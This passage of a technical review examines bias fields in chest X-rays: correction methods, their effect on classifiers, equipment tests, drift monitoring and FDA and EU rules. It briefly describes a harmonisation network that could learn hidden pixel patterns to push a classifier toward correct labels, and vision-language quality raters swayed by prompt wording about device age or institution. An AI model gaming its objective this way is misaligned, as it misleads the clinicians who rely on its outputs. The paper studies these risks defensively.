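| Patient B: true values | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| Patient B: bias field | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A correction program receives the same numbers for both patients, so it returns the same result for both. If it divides by Patient A's field, the lung becomes 100 everywhere, which is right for Patient A but erases Patient B's effusion. If it changes nothing, Patient B's effusion remains visible, but Patient A still appears to have one.

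These are only two of the possible explanations. For any smooth, positive pattern $h$,

$$X\cdot B=(X\cdot h)\cdot(B/h)$$

so a patient who looks like $X\cdot h$, imaged with the field $B/h$, would produce the same X-ray. A hazy opacity covering most of a lung causes the same ambiguity, as does the changing thickness of the body from the middle of the chest to its sides.

Correction is less likely to remove small abnormalities. If the image also contained a nodule 10% brighter than the middle of the lung, its pixel value would be 121. Dividing by 1.10 gives 110, which is still 10% above the corrected surrounding value of 100. Correction mainly risks removing signs of disease that change as slowly across the image as the field does.

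Kubecka and colleagues conclude that removing the bias field needs regularisation, meaning extra assumptions that rule out most of the possible answers. Correction methods differ mainly in the assumptions they add.

### Measuring the field outside the patient

The safest assumption is that the image should be uniformly bright wherever the beam reaches the detector without crossing the patient. Any smooth change in brightness there must come from the equipment. Dewaele and Behiels's (2008) patent, *Retrospective Correction of Inhomogeneities in Radiographs*, describes these areas as the only ones where the unevenness is directly measurable.

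Behiels and colleagues built their method for hand X-rays on this idea. It has five steps:

1. The program finds the straight edges of the area that metal blades shielded from the beam, and ignores everything outside them.
2. Starting from dark pixels along those edges, it adds neighbouring pixels of similar brightness until it has filled the background around the hand.
3. It averages the background along the direction from anode to cathode and adjusts five numbers in the heel formula, including the anode angle and the distance to the tube, until the formula matches this profile. It tries eight possible directions and keeps the best.
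4. It extends the fitted profile across the whole image, including the hand, and subtracts it.
5. It finds the background again in the corrected image, where the hand stands out more clearly, and refits the formula. Three or four rounds are usually enough.

The team tested the method on 137 hand X-rays. After correction, a single brightness threshold could separate the hand from the background, which had been impossible before because their pixel values overlapped.

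The researchers also checked how much a hand in the image disturbs the bias field estimate. They corrected an empty exposure once with a field fitted to that exposure and once with a field fitted to an image of an artificial hand. The standard deviation of the error rose from 12.4 with the first field to 27.1 with the second, which is still only about 3% of the 800-unit scale. The study included no chest images and no classifier.

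A chest X-ray usually has much less background, because the patient covers most of the detector. The only clear areas may be the corners above the shoulders and perhaps a strip beside each arm. The program then has to estimate the bias field over the lungs from these small areas at the edges of the image.

A small strip of background can give a poor estimate of the bias field. Suppose the illustrative tube from earlier is 1.8 m from the detector and the only background lies 14 to 20 cm from the centre on the cathode side. Under the heel formula, intensity changes by about 1% across that strip but by 17% across the whole detector. An error of 1% in the strip, perhaps from scatter or a little soft tissue, could double the estimated field or nearly cancel it. A strip on the anode side would be more useful, since intensity changes there by about 6%.

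Finished chest images cause two more problems. Export software often clips the background to pure black, which erases the field where the method needs to measure it. If the system has already applied flat-field correction, the remaining field is the ratio of two heel patterns, so the original formula no longer fits.

Other versions of the method need less knowledge of the tube. *Retrospective heel effect correction in conventional radiography* (Behiels, Maes and colleagues, 2001) includes one that searches for the correction that brings the distribution of background pixel values closest to a bell curve, so the image must still contain some background. The patent also describes a version that sorts every pixel into classes such as bone, soft tissue and air, then alternates between updating the classes and updating a smooth field. This version can use the whole image, but it assumes each class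 has one average brightness, and the brightness of soft tissue in a chest X-ray varies with its thickness.

### Sharpening the histogram

A histogram counts how many pixels have each value. If an image contains two tissues, each with one true value, its histogram has two spikes. A bias field spreads each spike over many values, so a program can look for the smooth field whose removal makes the histogram compact again.

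Kubecka and colleagues measure compactness with entropy, which is low when a few values account for most pixels:

$$H=-\sum_k P(k)\log_2 P(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of pixels with value $k$. Their program adjusts a smooth field until the corrected image has the lowest entropy it can find. On simulated photographs of the retina, the program removed about 70% of the unevenness the team added.

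The same rule would fail on the two chest patients. The five values from 100 to 120 have an entropy of 2.32 bits, while five values of 100 have zero entropy. The program would therefore remove the gradient for both patients, including the one with the effusion.

N4, a widely used correction method for MRI, also works on the histogram. Tustison, Avants and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *N4ITK* as an improvement on an earlier method, N3. It takes the logarithm of the image and then repeats this update:

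$$\hat u_n=\hat u_{n-1}-S\big\{\hat u_{n-1}-E[\hat u\mid\hat u_{n-1}]\big\}$$

Here $\hat u_n$ is the logarithmic image after $n$ rounds. ITK's *N4BiasFieldCorrectionImageFilter*, the documentation of the standard software, describes the loop as alternating between sharpening the histogram and smoothing the result. In more detail, each round works like this:

1. The program assumes that the field has blurred the true histogram with a narrow bell curve, and it reverses the blur to get sharper peaks.
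2. For each pixel, it calculates the expected true value given the current one. This is $E[\hat u\mid\hat u_{n-1}]$, and it usually lies closer to a peak.
3. It subtracts the expected value from the current one at every pixel. The resulting map contains the field, but also noise and anatomy.
4. It fits a smooth B-spline surface to the map, which is the operation $S$, and subtracts this surface from the image.

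Suppose that lung tissue has a peak at 100, but most lung pixels on the left side have the value 104, and the program estimates their true value as 101. The natural logarithms of 104 and 101 differ by about 0.03. This difference extends across the whole left side, so it remains after smoothing and the program removes it. Random noise puts some pixels above the peak and others below it, so smoothing mostly cancels these differences.

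N3 recalculates the whole field in every round, whereas N4 estimates only the field left after earlier rounds and adds the estimates together. N4 also starts with a very coarse grid for the surface and then refines it. On simulated brain scans, N4 recovered the true field better than N3 when there was more noise or the grid was finer, while N3 did comparatively well with little noise and the coarsest grid. Tustison and colleagues tested both methods only on MRI.

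Neither N3 nor N4 takes a list of tissues as input, so N4 does not seem limited to images with only a few types of tissue. Sled, Zijdenbos and Evans (1998), who introduced N3 in *A nonparametric method for automatic correction of intensity nonuniformity in MRI data*, present the lack of such a list as an advantage. Larsen, Iglesias and Van Leemput show in *N3 Bias Field Correction Explained as a Bayesian Modeling Method* that N3 in effect describes the histogram with 200 overlapping bell curves, far more than the number of tissues in a brain.

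However, the method needs a histogram with true peaks to sharpen. A brain scan has them because white matter and grey matter each have a fairly constant brightness. Even on brain scans, Larsen and colleagues note that N3 works well only after other software has removed the skull and everything else outside the brain. Each pixel in a chest X-ray combines all the tissues along a ray, so the histogram is naturally broad. N4 could easily correct for that breadth as if a bias field had caused it.

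N4 is also designed for a field that multiplies the pixel values. If a finished X-ray's pixel values are already logarithmic, the field is added to them instead, so the software would have to skip N4's logarithm step.

In MRI, developers still use N4 before training classifiers. *Multi-Architecture Deep Learning for Early Alzheimer’s Detection in MRI* explains that, without it, a network might learn from brightness gradients instead of anatomy. The same reasoning applies to X-rays, but the evidence that N4 finds the right gradient in MRI doesn't show that it does so in X-rays.

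### Filtering out slow changes

Homomorphic filtering uses a simpler assumption, that everything slow is field and everything fast is anatomy. The program takes the logarithm of the image, weakens its low frequencies and reverses the logarithm. One way to do this is to subtract a heavily blurred copy:

$$\log\hat X=\log X^a-G(\log X^a)+m$$

Here $G$ replaces each pixel with the average over a wide window, and $m$ is a constant that restores the overall brightness. If the image is already logarithmic, the program can leave out both logarithms.

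Subtracting the blurred copy weakens large opacities more than small ones. If an opacity fills a fraction $f$ of the window around its centre, the blurred copy contains that fraction of its contrast there, so subtraction leaves a fraction $1-f$. A nodule that fills 1% of the window keeps 99% of its contrast at the centre, while an opacity that fills 60% keeps 40%. Healthy lung beside a large opacity also becomes darker than it should, because its window includes part of the opacity. A wider window preserves more of the contrast of large opacities but removes less of the bias field.

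Histogram equalisation and CLAHE are more common in chest X-ray research. Ordinary histogram equalisation gives each pixel a new value according to its brightness rank in the image, so that the output uses the whole brightness range fairly evenly. It can largely undo a global intensity change, but not a bias field, because it applies one rule to the whole image.

CLAHE, the contrast-limited version, calculates a separate rule for each small tile. The contrast limit cuts off tall peaks in the tile's histogram and spreads the excess over the other values. *Enhancement of Mammographic Images Using Histogram-Based Techniques for Their Classification Using CNN* explains that CLAHE avoids excessive contrast, which would turn faint noise in a nearly uniform tile into a strong pattern. To hide the borders between tiles, the program usually blends the rules of the nearest ones.

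Suppose the lung values in one tile run from 100 to 120. In a tile where the bias field multiplies values by 1.1, the same tissue runs from 110 to 132. Without the contrast limit, equalisation stretches both tiles to the full range and the difference disappears. But if an effusion raises the values in another tile to between 150 and 180, equalisation removes that difference too. The contrast limit and the blending preserve some of the difference caused by the effusion, but also some of the bias field.

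Ahmad, Saudagar and colleagues (2023) write in *Prognosis Prediction in COVID-19 Patients through Deep Feature Space Reasoning* that CLAHE effectively eliminates the problems of uneven illumination in chest X-rays, and they show X-rays that look clearer after processing. However, a clearer image is not necessarily easier for a network to classify. In Sutariya and Petersen's experiment, CLAHE left the diagnostic AUROC almost unchanged.

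### Effects on chest X-ray classifiers

In *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared how several kinds of preprocessing affected a classifier. They trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays using images from one digital system in Vietnam, then tested them on images from other machines. They preprocessed each network's training and test images in the same way.

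Their own method, the XM-pipeline, stretches the histogram of each image and sets its minimum to the darkest value inside the lungs. During training, it also varies contrast, sharpness and noise. The networks for the three standard methods trained only on rotated and mirrored copies. One of these methods was unsharp masking, which strengthens fine detail by comparing the image with a blurred copy. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over ten training runs:

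| Test images | No pipeline | Histogram equalisation | CLAHE | Unsharp masking | XM-pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system as in training | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| A different digital system | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.914 | 0.948 |
| A storage phosphor system | 0.658 | 0.917 | 0.705 | 0.544 | 0.944 |
| A storage phosphor system with a mobile X-ray source | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.949 |

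The results from the first storage phosphor system are the most informative. Plain histogram equalisation raised the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.917, even though it can't correct a bias field. CLAHE, which can reduce a bias field, raised it only to 0.705. So the main problem with those images was probably their overall tone, not shading from one side to the other. Shin and colleagues used raw pixel values without the usual display settings, which makes differences in tone larger.

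The mobile source is closer to the bedside equipment that may produce strong residual fields. On its images, the standard methods did slightly worse than no pipeline. But this test had only 204 images, taken from people attending medical check-ups rather than seriously ill patients in bed, and nobody measured how uneven the images were.

The team also changed the gamma of the original system's test images. At a gamma of 5.0, the AUROC was 0.821 for the XM-pipeline, 0.662 for CLAHE, 0.636 for histogram equalisation and 0.565 for unsharp masking. At a gamma of 0.2, the XM-pipeline scored 0.946 and histogram equalisation 0.943.

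The XM-pipeline had an advantage in this test because its network had trained on gamma changes. Shin and colleagues do not report separate results for the histogram adjustment and the augmentation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the images.

The poor result for histogram equalisation is also odd. A gamma curve doesn't change the ranks of the pixels, so equalisation should cancel it. Rounding may explain the result. On an 8-bit scale, raising values to the fifth power turns roughly the darkest third into 0 or 1, and equalisation can't recover the lost detail. Or the team may have changed the gamma after equalising the images. Either way, gamma applies the same curve to the whole image, so these scores are not evidence about bias fields.

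Many studies apply equalisation to every image, so they can't show its effect. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, combined it with isolating the lungs, cropping and suppressing the ribs. They varied the other steps but always equalised first, so their best accuracy on a separate dataset, 89%, doesn't show how much equalisation helped.

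### A direct test in breast ultrasound

In *Is Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction Useful for Classification of Breast Cancer in Sonograms* (2018), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained networks to tell benign from malignant tumours in ultrasound images, once with the original images and once with corrected ones. The correction treats each image as two regions of uniform brightness, the tumour and its surroundings, plus a smooth polynomial surface. It finds the surface that leaves the smallest squared error, then removes it from the image.

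They used their own image collection and a public one called BUSIS. Their preferred network was a stacked denoising autoencoder, a small network that first learns to reconstruct images from damaged copies. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on their own images and from 75% to 83% on BUSIS.

However, the test sets contained only 27 and 40 images, so these gains amount to five and three more correct answers. The team also tested four convolutional networks. The published counts give these numbers of correct answers:

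| Network | Own collection, original | Own collection, corrected | BUSIS, original | BUSIS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked autoencoder | 17 of 27 | 22 of 27 | 30 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| AlexNet | 12 of 27 | 10 of 27 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Inception v3 | 12 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 27 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| ResNet | 13 of 27 | 14 of 27 | 29 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| DenseNet | 14 of 27 | 13 of 27 | 29 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

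Correcting the bias field improved classification in six of the ten comparisons, made no difference in one and worsened it in three. Lee and colleagues conclude that correction is useful, and it was for their preferred network on these few images. The results for the convolutional networks, which are more like today's X-ray classifiers, are too mixed to show whether correction helps in general.

The breast images were also easier for the program to correct than chest X-rays would be. A breast tumour is a compact region with an edge, so a model with two even regions approximates it reasonably well, but an effusion that fades into the lung doesn't fit that model.

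### Learned correction

A network can also learn to correct images. *DeepN4* describes one that takes an MRI scan and predicts the logarithm of the field that N4 would find. Such a network can save time, but because it learns to match N4's output, it also reproduces N4's mistakes.

*Zero-shot Bias Correction* (2025) needs no training data because it fits a model to each MRI scan separately. It requires the corrected image multiplied by the estimated field to match the original. Both explanations of the chest X-ray meet this requirement exactly, so the choice between them depends on the method's other assumptions about what an even image looks like.

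Recent learned methods for X-rays mostly correct other differences. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, try to make images from one make of scanner resemble those from another. This is called harmonisation. Their network looks at an image and chooses a set of numbers $\alpha_n$, which the program uses to adjust every pixel in several steps:

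$$I_n=I_{n-1}+\alpha_n I_{n-1}(1-I_{n-1})$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. If $\alpha_n$ is 0.4, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while pure black and pure white stay the same. Every pixel goes through the same curve, so the method can't remove a bias field.

The team trains the correction network by passing its output to a fixed classifier and rewarding both correct diagnoses and resemblance to images from the familiar scanner. They deliberately kept the network from altering pixels individually, because a network that could do so might learn to add hidden patterns that push the classifier towards the right label. A more flexible version that could remove bias fields would bring back some of that risk.

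On mammograms from one unfamiliar scanner, the AUROC for classifying breast density was 0.52 with simple scaling, 0.80 with the scanner's display settings and 0.89 with the learned curve. The display settings, which require no learning, therefore gave most of the learned curve's improvement over simple scaling.

On chest X-rays, precision for pneumonia (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) rose from 55% to 71%, but recall (the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags) fell from 97% to 73%. The test had 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, so this means about 48 fewer false alarms and 24 more missed cases. Without an AUROC, it's hard to tell whether the classifier became better at recognising pneumonia or mainly flagged fewer people.

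The method also failed in a way that resembles the effusion example. For two scanners, the training images included only the middle two of the four breast-density classes. On one of these scanners, the network made images of the least dense breasts too bright and those of the densest too dark. Lu and colleagues suspect that the missing classes caused this. The network apparently treated unusual anatomy as an exposure error and made it look more ordinary.

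Supplying information about anatomy and physics can reduce such mistakes. *Beam Hardening Correction in Clinical X-ray Dark-Field Chest Radiography* (Kaster and Lochschmidt, 2025) addresses a different artefact, the false signal that bones create in a newer type of chest image showing the fine structure of the lungs. A network outlines the ribs and collarbones, and a physical model uses the outlines to estimate the false signal. A comparable method for bias fields could use the tube angle, distance and detector position, if the hospital stores them.

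### Correcting in training, in use or both

A classifier learns its thresholds from its training images, so correcting only some images can do more harm than correcting none. Suppose a classifier detects effusions from how much whiter the lower lung is than the upper lung. The difference is 12 in healthy patients whose image has no bias field, 20 in healthy patients whose image has one, and 30 in patients with an effusion. The classifier's threshold is halfway between the first and last groups, at 21, so it classifies all three groups correctly if no images are corrected. If a program that halves all smooth differences in brightness is applied only to new images, the difference in patients with an effusion falls to 15, and the classifier misses the effusions.

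| Training images | Images in use | Threshold | Healthy | Healthy with field | Effusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 21 | 12 | 20 | 30 | All correct |
| Corrected | Corrected | 10.5 | 6 | 10 | 15 | All correct |
| Original | Corrected | 21 | 6 | 10 | 15 | Misses the effusion |
| Corrected | Original | 10.5 | 12 | 20 | 30 | Flags everyone |

Correcting both sets avoids the mismatch, but in this example it's no better than correcting neither, because the program shrinks the field and the effusion by the same proportion. Correction helps only if it removes a larger proportion of the field than of the disease.

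Shin and colleagues preprocessed their images for both training and testing. Lee and colleagues trained and tested on corrected images in one arm of their experiment and on originals in the other. Lu and colleagues corrected images only when the classifier was in use, but they trained the correction to suit that classifier, which had already learned from another scanner's images. A general-purpose program such as N4 is not trained to suit a particular classifier, so adding it to an existing product would require at least retesting the product and probably retraining its classifier.

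Hospitals can adapt the classifier to their own images instead of correcting the images. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on detecting chest disease in Thai hospitals, refers to an earlier study by the same team in which local adaptation recovered much of the lost performance. The 2026 paper attributes such losses to differences in equipment, imaging protocols, disease prevalence and labelling. Adaptation can address all of these, whereas image correction can address only differences in equipment and some differences in protocol. But adaptation needs local training images, and a network adapted to one hospital's bias field may depend on that field staying the same.

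None of these studies tried all four combinations of original and corrected images on X-rays with a known bias field. Researchers could do so by adding realistic fields to half of a test set. They should also correct images without an added field from patients with large effusions or diffuse opacities. Any fall in those patients' disease scores would directly measure how much evidence of disease the correction removes.

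## Testing and monitoring classifiers in clinical use

Hospitals already test their X-ray equipment for uneven brightness, mainly to protect the quality of images that people read. These tests would detect some bias fields that could mislead a classifier and miss others, depending on how strong the field is and whether it appears under test conditions.

### Routine equipment tests

Three of the tests that Ireland and colleagues recommend for Australia and New Zealand are relevant to bias fields. All three use flat images, which are taken without a patient. The recommendations are not legally binding.

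| Test | Frequency | What staff check | Limit | What can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual uniformity | Monthly | The whole image, by eye | No significant shaded or bright areas | Shading the inspector considers insignificant |
| Constancy | Monthly | Average pixel value in the centre | Within 20% of the baseline | Any field that leaves the centre unchanged |
| Measured uniformity | At acceptance, then every two years | The centre and all four corners | Every corner within 10% of the centre | A difference of up to about 20% between opposite sides |

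The visual check can be quite sensitive because staff view the image with a narrow display window. If the range from black to white covers only 10% of the signal, a 3% gradient takes up almost a third of the grey scale. The constancy test uses only the centre of the image so that the heel effect doesn't disturb the result.

For the measured test, the physicist first converts pixel values to radiation dose. If $m_c$ is the average in the centre and $m_j$ the average in corner $j$, the test requires

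$$\max_j \frac{|m_j-m_c|}{m_c} < 10\%$$

A field can meet the 10% limit while falling steadily from 1.09 on one side to 0.91 on the other, which makes the first side 20% brighter than the second. Almost the same field appeared in the earlier normalisation example, where healthy lung at one end became brighter than an opacity at the other. Ireland and colleagues justify the test by the risk that shading could mimic or hide disease in clinical images, but they don't derive the limit from the performance of any classifier.

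The test conditions matter as much as the limit. Ireland and colleagues advise recalibrating the detector before the measured test if nobody has done so recently. The test then measures the detector at its best rather than as it was the week before. They recommend making the constancy exposure, which staff also use for the visual check, with the manufacturer's calibration filter and at the distance that suits the most common grid. Flat-field correction is likely to work well in that set-up.

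A portable detector would fail the measured test if a physicist tested it reversed, because the 33% gradient that Li and colleagues found would make each edge differ from the centre by roughly 16%. A physicist who tests the detector only in its normal position won't see that gradient. Radiologists noticed it in clinical images and complained. Ireland and colleagues recommend reviewing such complaints every three months, but this review can find only the problems that people report.

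### The MD Anderson case

On 1 June 2015, a radiologist at MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, complained about prominent grid lines in a chest X-ray. Carver, Willis and colleagues traced the probable cause to a computer failure eight years earlier (*Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0*, 2018).

The machine's anti-scatter grid is fixed in front of the detector, so its lead strips cast nearly the same fine lines on every image. If engineers calibrate the detector with the grid in place, the correction removes most of the lines. With the wrong calibration file, the lines remain, and the image-processing software can exaggerate them. The X-ray also had white borders along the skin and some bones, which staff recognised as another sign of poor calibration.

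Engineers recalibrated the detector that day, and both problems largely disappeared. However, the machine had been passing its weekly automatic test all along. These are some of the results:

| Measurement | 29 May 2015, before recalibration | 1 June 2015, after recalibration | Manufacturer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global brightness non-uniformity | 2.81 | 1.78 | At most 10 |
| Local brightness non-uniformity | 0.67 | 0.61 | At most 5 |
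| Contrast-to-noise ratio for the faintest test pattern | 6.85 | 12.91 | At least 3 |

The contrast-to-noise ratio compares the brightness difference between two areas with the random variation in the image. It nearly doubled after the recalibration, but even before that it was more than twice the minimum.

Carver and colleagues then searched the hospital's records. In the weekly tests, the ratio was normal the first time it was measured after engineers installed a new detector on 5 August 2014, but it had fallen by the following week. Annual measurements of signal and noise had been outside published limits since 2009, but nobody had compared them with those limits.

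The service records provided the likely explanation. In June 2007, the computer that stored the detector's calibration failed. Engineers loaded an old backup file onto its replacement instead of making a new calibration, and the replacement then failed to save later calibrations. When the new detector arrived in 2014, the stored file did not match it at all.

Staff carried out 421 chest examinations between the detector replacement and the complaint. To find out how the images had changed, the team used software to measure ten properties of each of 93 chest X-rays taken before, during and after this period. The average noise in the lungs rose from 55.5 before the replacement to 80.8 during the fault, then fell to 61.3 after recalibration. The average pixel value in the lungs fell by about 7%, from 3,837 to 3,577, and then returned to 3,827.

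A classifier would therefore have received noisier images with visible grid lines, white borders and altered lung values. Shrinking the images would have averaged away much of the noise and many of the lines, but not the change in lung values. The contrast between the lungs and the area below the diaphragm also rose, so subtracting a single average value from each image would not necessarily have corrected the lung values.

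Nobody ran a classifier on these images, so the effect on diagnosis is unknown. If the hospital had set a classifier's threshold using images from the faulty period, repairing the detector might have made that threshold wrong.

Global non-uniformity was low throughout, so the fault was not mainly a bias field. But the same calibration file also corrects smooth shading, so a wrong file could leave a bias field that stays within the manufacturer's limit for months, as the poor contrast-to-noise ratio did.

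### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Robustness tests measure how the bias field affects a classifier, whereas equipment tests measure the field itself. Most robustness research looks for the most harmful change within some limit, as Tian and colleagues did with their attack.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that a different question is more useful in clinics: how often would a random change make the classifier wrong? They define the probabilistic robustness of an image $x$ as

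$$R(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta\sim p,\;\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is a random change drawn from the distribution $p$, and $\gamma$ limits the size of $\delta$. A value of 1 means the classifier is right for essentially every change that can occur, and 0.9 means it is wrong for a tenth of them.

For a bias field, the random change is a multiplication:

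$$R(X)=\Pr_{B\sim p}\big[f(X\cdot B)=y\big]$$

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies pneumonia in one X-ray unless a strong field darkens the right side. The shares below are invented, but the field strengths are similar to those that Li and colleagues measured:

| Field | Share at a wall stand | Share at the bedside | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 95% | 60% | Correct |
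| About 6% | 4.9% | 30% | Correct |
| 33%, left side darker | 0.05% | 5% | Correct |
| 33%, right side darker | 0.05% | 5% | Wrong |
| **Probabilistic robustness** | **99.95%** | **95%** | |

A worst-case test gives the same result in both places, because a field that causes the classifier to make an error exists in both. The probabilistic test shows that the risk for this X-ray is 100 times higher at the bedside. A researcher who had no measurements and gave all four fields equal weight would estimate the risk at 75%, which is wrong for both places.

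The method therefore needs measurements of field strength and of how often each strength occurs. Li and colleagues give a range of strengths but not their frequencies. A hospital could estimate the frequencies by recording how radiographers position portable detectors over a few weeks, then taking flat images in the same positions.

Detecting rare failures requires testing an image with many random bias fields. If a classifier is right for all of 1,000 fields, its true failure rate for that image could still be as high as about 0.3%. Testing many patients' images with a few fields each is usually a better use of computing time than testing one image with many, because the hospital needs to know the average failure rate over its patients.

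Zhang and colleagues tested two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on microscope images of nine types of bowel tissue. The study did not include X-rays or bias fields. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on the original images. Its probabilistic robustness was 62.8% for one direction of brightness change, 76.8% for the other, and 40.2% for motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the original images but not consistently more robust.

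These percentages depend on the changes the team chose, and the paper doesn't report how strong they were. The brightness changes could be much larger or much smaller than those a working microscope produces. The study is a useful demonstration of the method, but its figures provide almost no information about X-ray equipment.

Probabilistic robustness doesn't completely replace worst-case testing. A classifier with an average robustness of 99.95% can still fail often for a small group of patients, and an attacker doesn't choose bias fields at random.

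### Image-quality gates

A quality gate is software that checks each image before it reaches the classifier and holds back those that seem unsuitable. A recent idea is to do this check with a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and produces text.

In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on MediMeta-C, Imam and colleagues' benchmark of altered medical images. They asked each model to rate images from 1 to 5, then calculated how much the average score changed when the images were degraded. The benchmark's unaltered chest X-rays received an average score of 3.54.

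| Change | Average change in the quality score |
|---|---|
| Global brightness changes | −0.8% |
| Pixelation | −20.6% |
| Prompt states that the image came from "an old device" | −14.7% |
| Prompt states that the image came from a world-class institution | +17.2% |

The last two rows show results for identical, unaltered images. A few words about the equipment had about 18 times as much effect as changes in brightness. Some models gave noisy images higher scores. InternVL-14B, for example, rated one set of mammograms 31% higher after the team added noise.

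The same benchmark's brightness changes made RobustMedCLIP less accurate on chest X-rays, so a gate that hardly reacts to brightness could let through images that a classifier gets wrong. Ignoring brightness could still be reasonable if the gate only checks whether images are good enough for a radiologist. The comparison between quality scores and accuracy is rough, because the scores are averages over seven types of image and the brightness changes were global.

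Ouaari and colleagues did not test a bias field. Like a global brightness change, a smooth field leaves edges and fine detail mostly intact, so these models might well not respond to it. They might respond more strongly to uneven shading that makes an image look faulty. Testing them on X-rays with known bias fields would show which is the case.

A hospital that uses such a gate should leave the equipment's age and the institution's name out of the prompt. Otherwise, the gate might reject good bedside images because the machine is old, or accept bad ones because the hospital is famous.

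Simpler gates could check the file's technical data instead of analyzing the image. If the system records the tube's distance and the detector's orientation, software could flag any exposure that doesn't match the calibration. This would catch a reversed detector even when the patient's anatomy hides the gradient, but not an incorrect calibration file.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the images or in the classifier's answers after a hospital starts using the classifier. To detect drift, software tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the value leaves its normal range. A graph that shows the measurement over time along with the limits of this range is called a control chart.

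Carver and colleagues drew one for lung noise. Its first alarm would have come on 20 August 2014, about two weeks after the detector was replaced and more than nine months before the radiologist complained. This is good evidence that clinical X-rays can reveal a calibration fault without special test exposures.

The result is retrospective, however. The team set the limits using images from after the repair, which were not available in August 2014. They also selected the images from periods when they already knew whether the detector was working properly, and did not report how often the chart would raise false alarms on machines without faults.

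One pair of limits also looks too narrow for single images. The 95% interval for lung noise after the repair runs from 58.0 to 64.6, a width that matches the uncertainty of the mean of 20 images rather than the spread between patients. If the interval does describe the mean, individual values vary by about 7 units around that mean, and nearly two-thirds of normal images would fall outside the interval. A practical chart would need to use wider limits or plot averages of several images.

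The software measures ten properties, but none of them directly compares the brightness of the left and right lungs, so a side-to-side bias field could easily go unnoticed. The contrast between the lungs and the area below the diaphragm might reveal a vertical gradient.

A monitor for bias fields could measure the difference in average log brightness between the two sides of every chest X-ray. In a single image, the effects of anatomy and equipment on this difference cannot be separated with certainty. Over many patients, much of the random variation in anatomy averages out, while the effect of a constant field remains.

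Suppose the difference varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a calibration fault adds 0.05, or about 5%. The fault can't be detected in a single image, but averaging over 100 images reduces the standard deviation to 0.015, less than a third of the fault's effect. The normal average need not be zero, since the heart makes the chest asymmetrical, so the monitor only has to compare each new average with the usual one for that machine.

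Occasional strong fields are harder to detect this way. If radiographers reverse the detector for five of the 100 patients and each reversal adds 0.30, the average again changes by only 0.015, about the same as the random variation. Grouping the images by detector position would help, if the system stores it. A change in the patients could also cause a false alarm, for instance if a ward started treating more people with fluid on one side of the chest.

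Hospitals can also monitor the share of patients whom the classifier flags, which requires no image analysis and no confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a classifier normally flags 10% of patients, and a strong bias field raises this to 18%. If every image has the field, a few hundred images make the change obvious. If only one image in 20 has it, the share rises to 10.4%, and reliably detecting that change takes roughly 50,000 images.

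A stable share of positive results doesn't guarantee that the classifier is working, because a bias field might cause as many missed cases as false alarms. Detecting that requires comparing the classifier's results with later diagnoses, at least for a sample of patients.

### Requirements in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. It covers what manufacturers should submit before selling an AI-enabled device and how they should manage the device throughout its life. The FDA labels the draft "not for implementation", and its recommendations are non-binding.

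The FDA's guidance on AI was still a draft in October 2026, so it does not oblige manufacturers to test for bias fields or other acquisition artefacts, which are faults that arise while the equipment takes the image. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Retraining a classifier on realistic bias fields could be one of them. The guidance deals with how manufacturers update a device, so it doesn't set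 a minimum level of robustness to uneven images.

Rules for devices that use generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. A vision-language model that reads X-rays could be one of these devices.

### Requirements in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, sets a more explicit duty. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, lists the Act as in force, but this duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

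Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not name acquisition artefacts, but a wrong calibration file or a reversed detector would plausibly count as a fault in the system's environment, which the article covers. Its cybersecurity rules do name adversarial examples. The article therefore covers a deliberate attack like Tian and colleagues' more explicitly than the accidental bias fields that hospitals are more likely to encounter.

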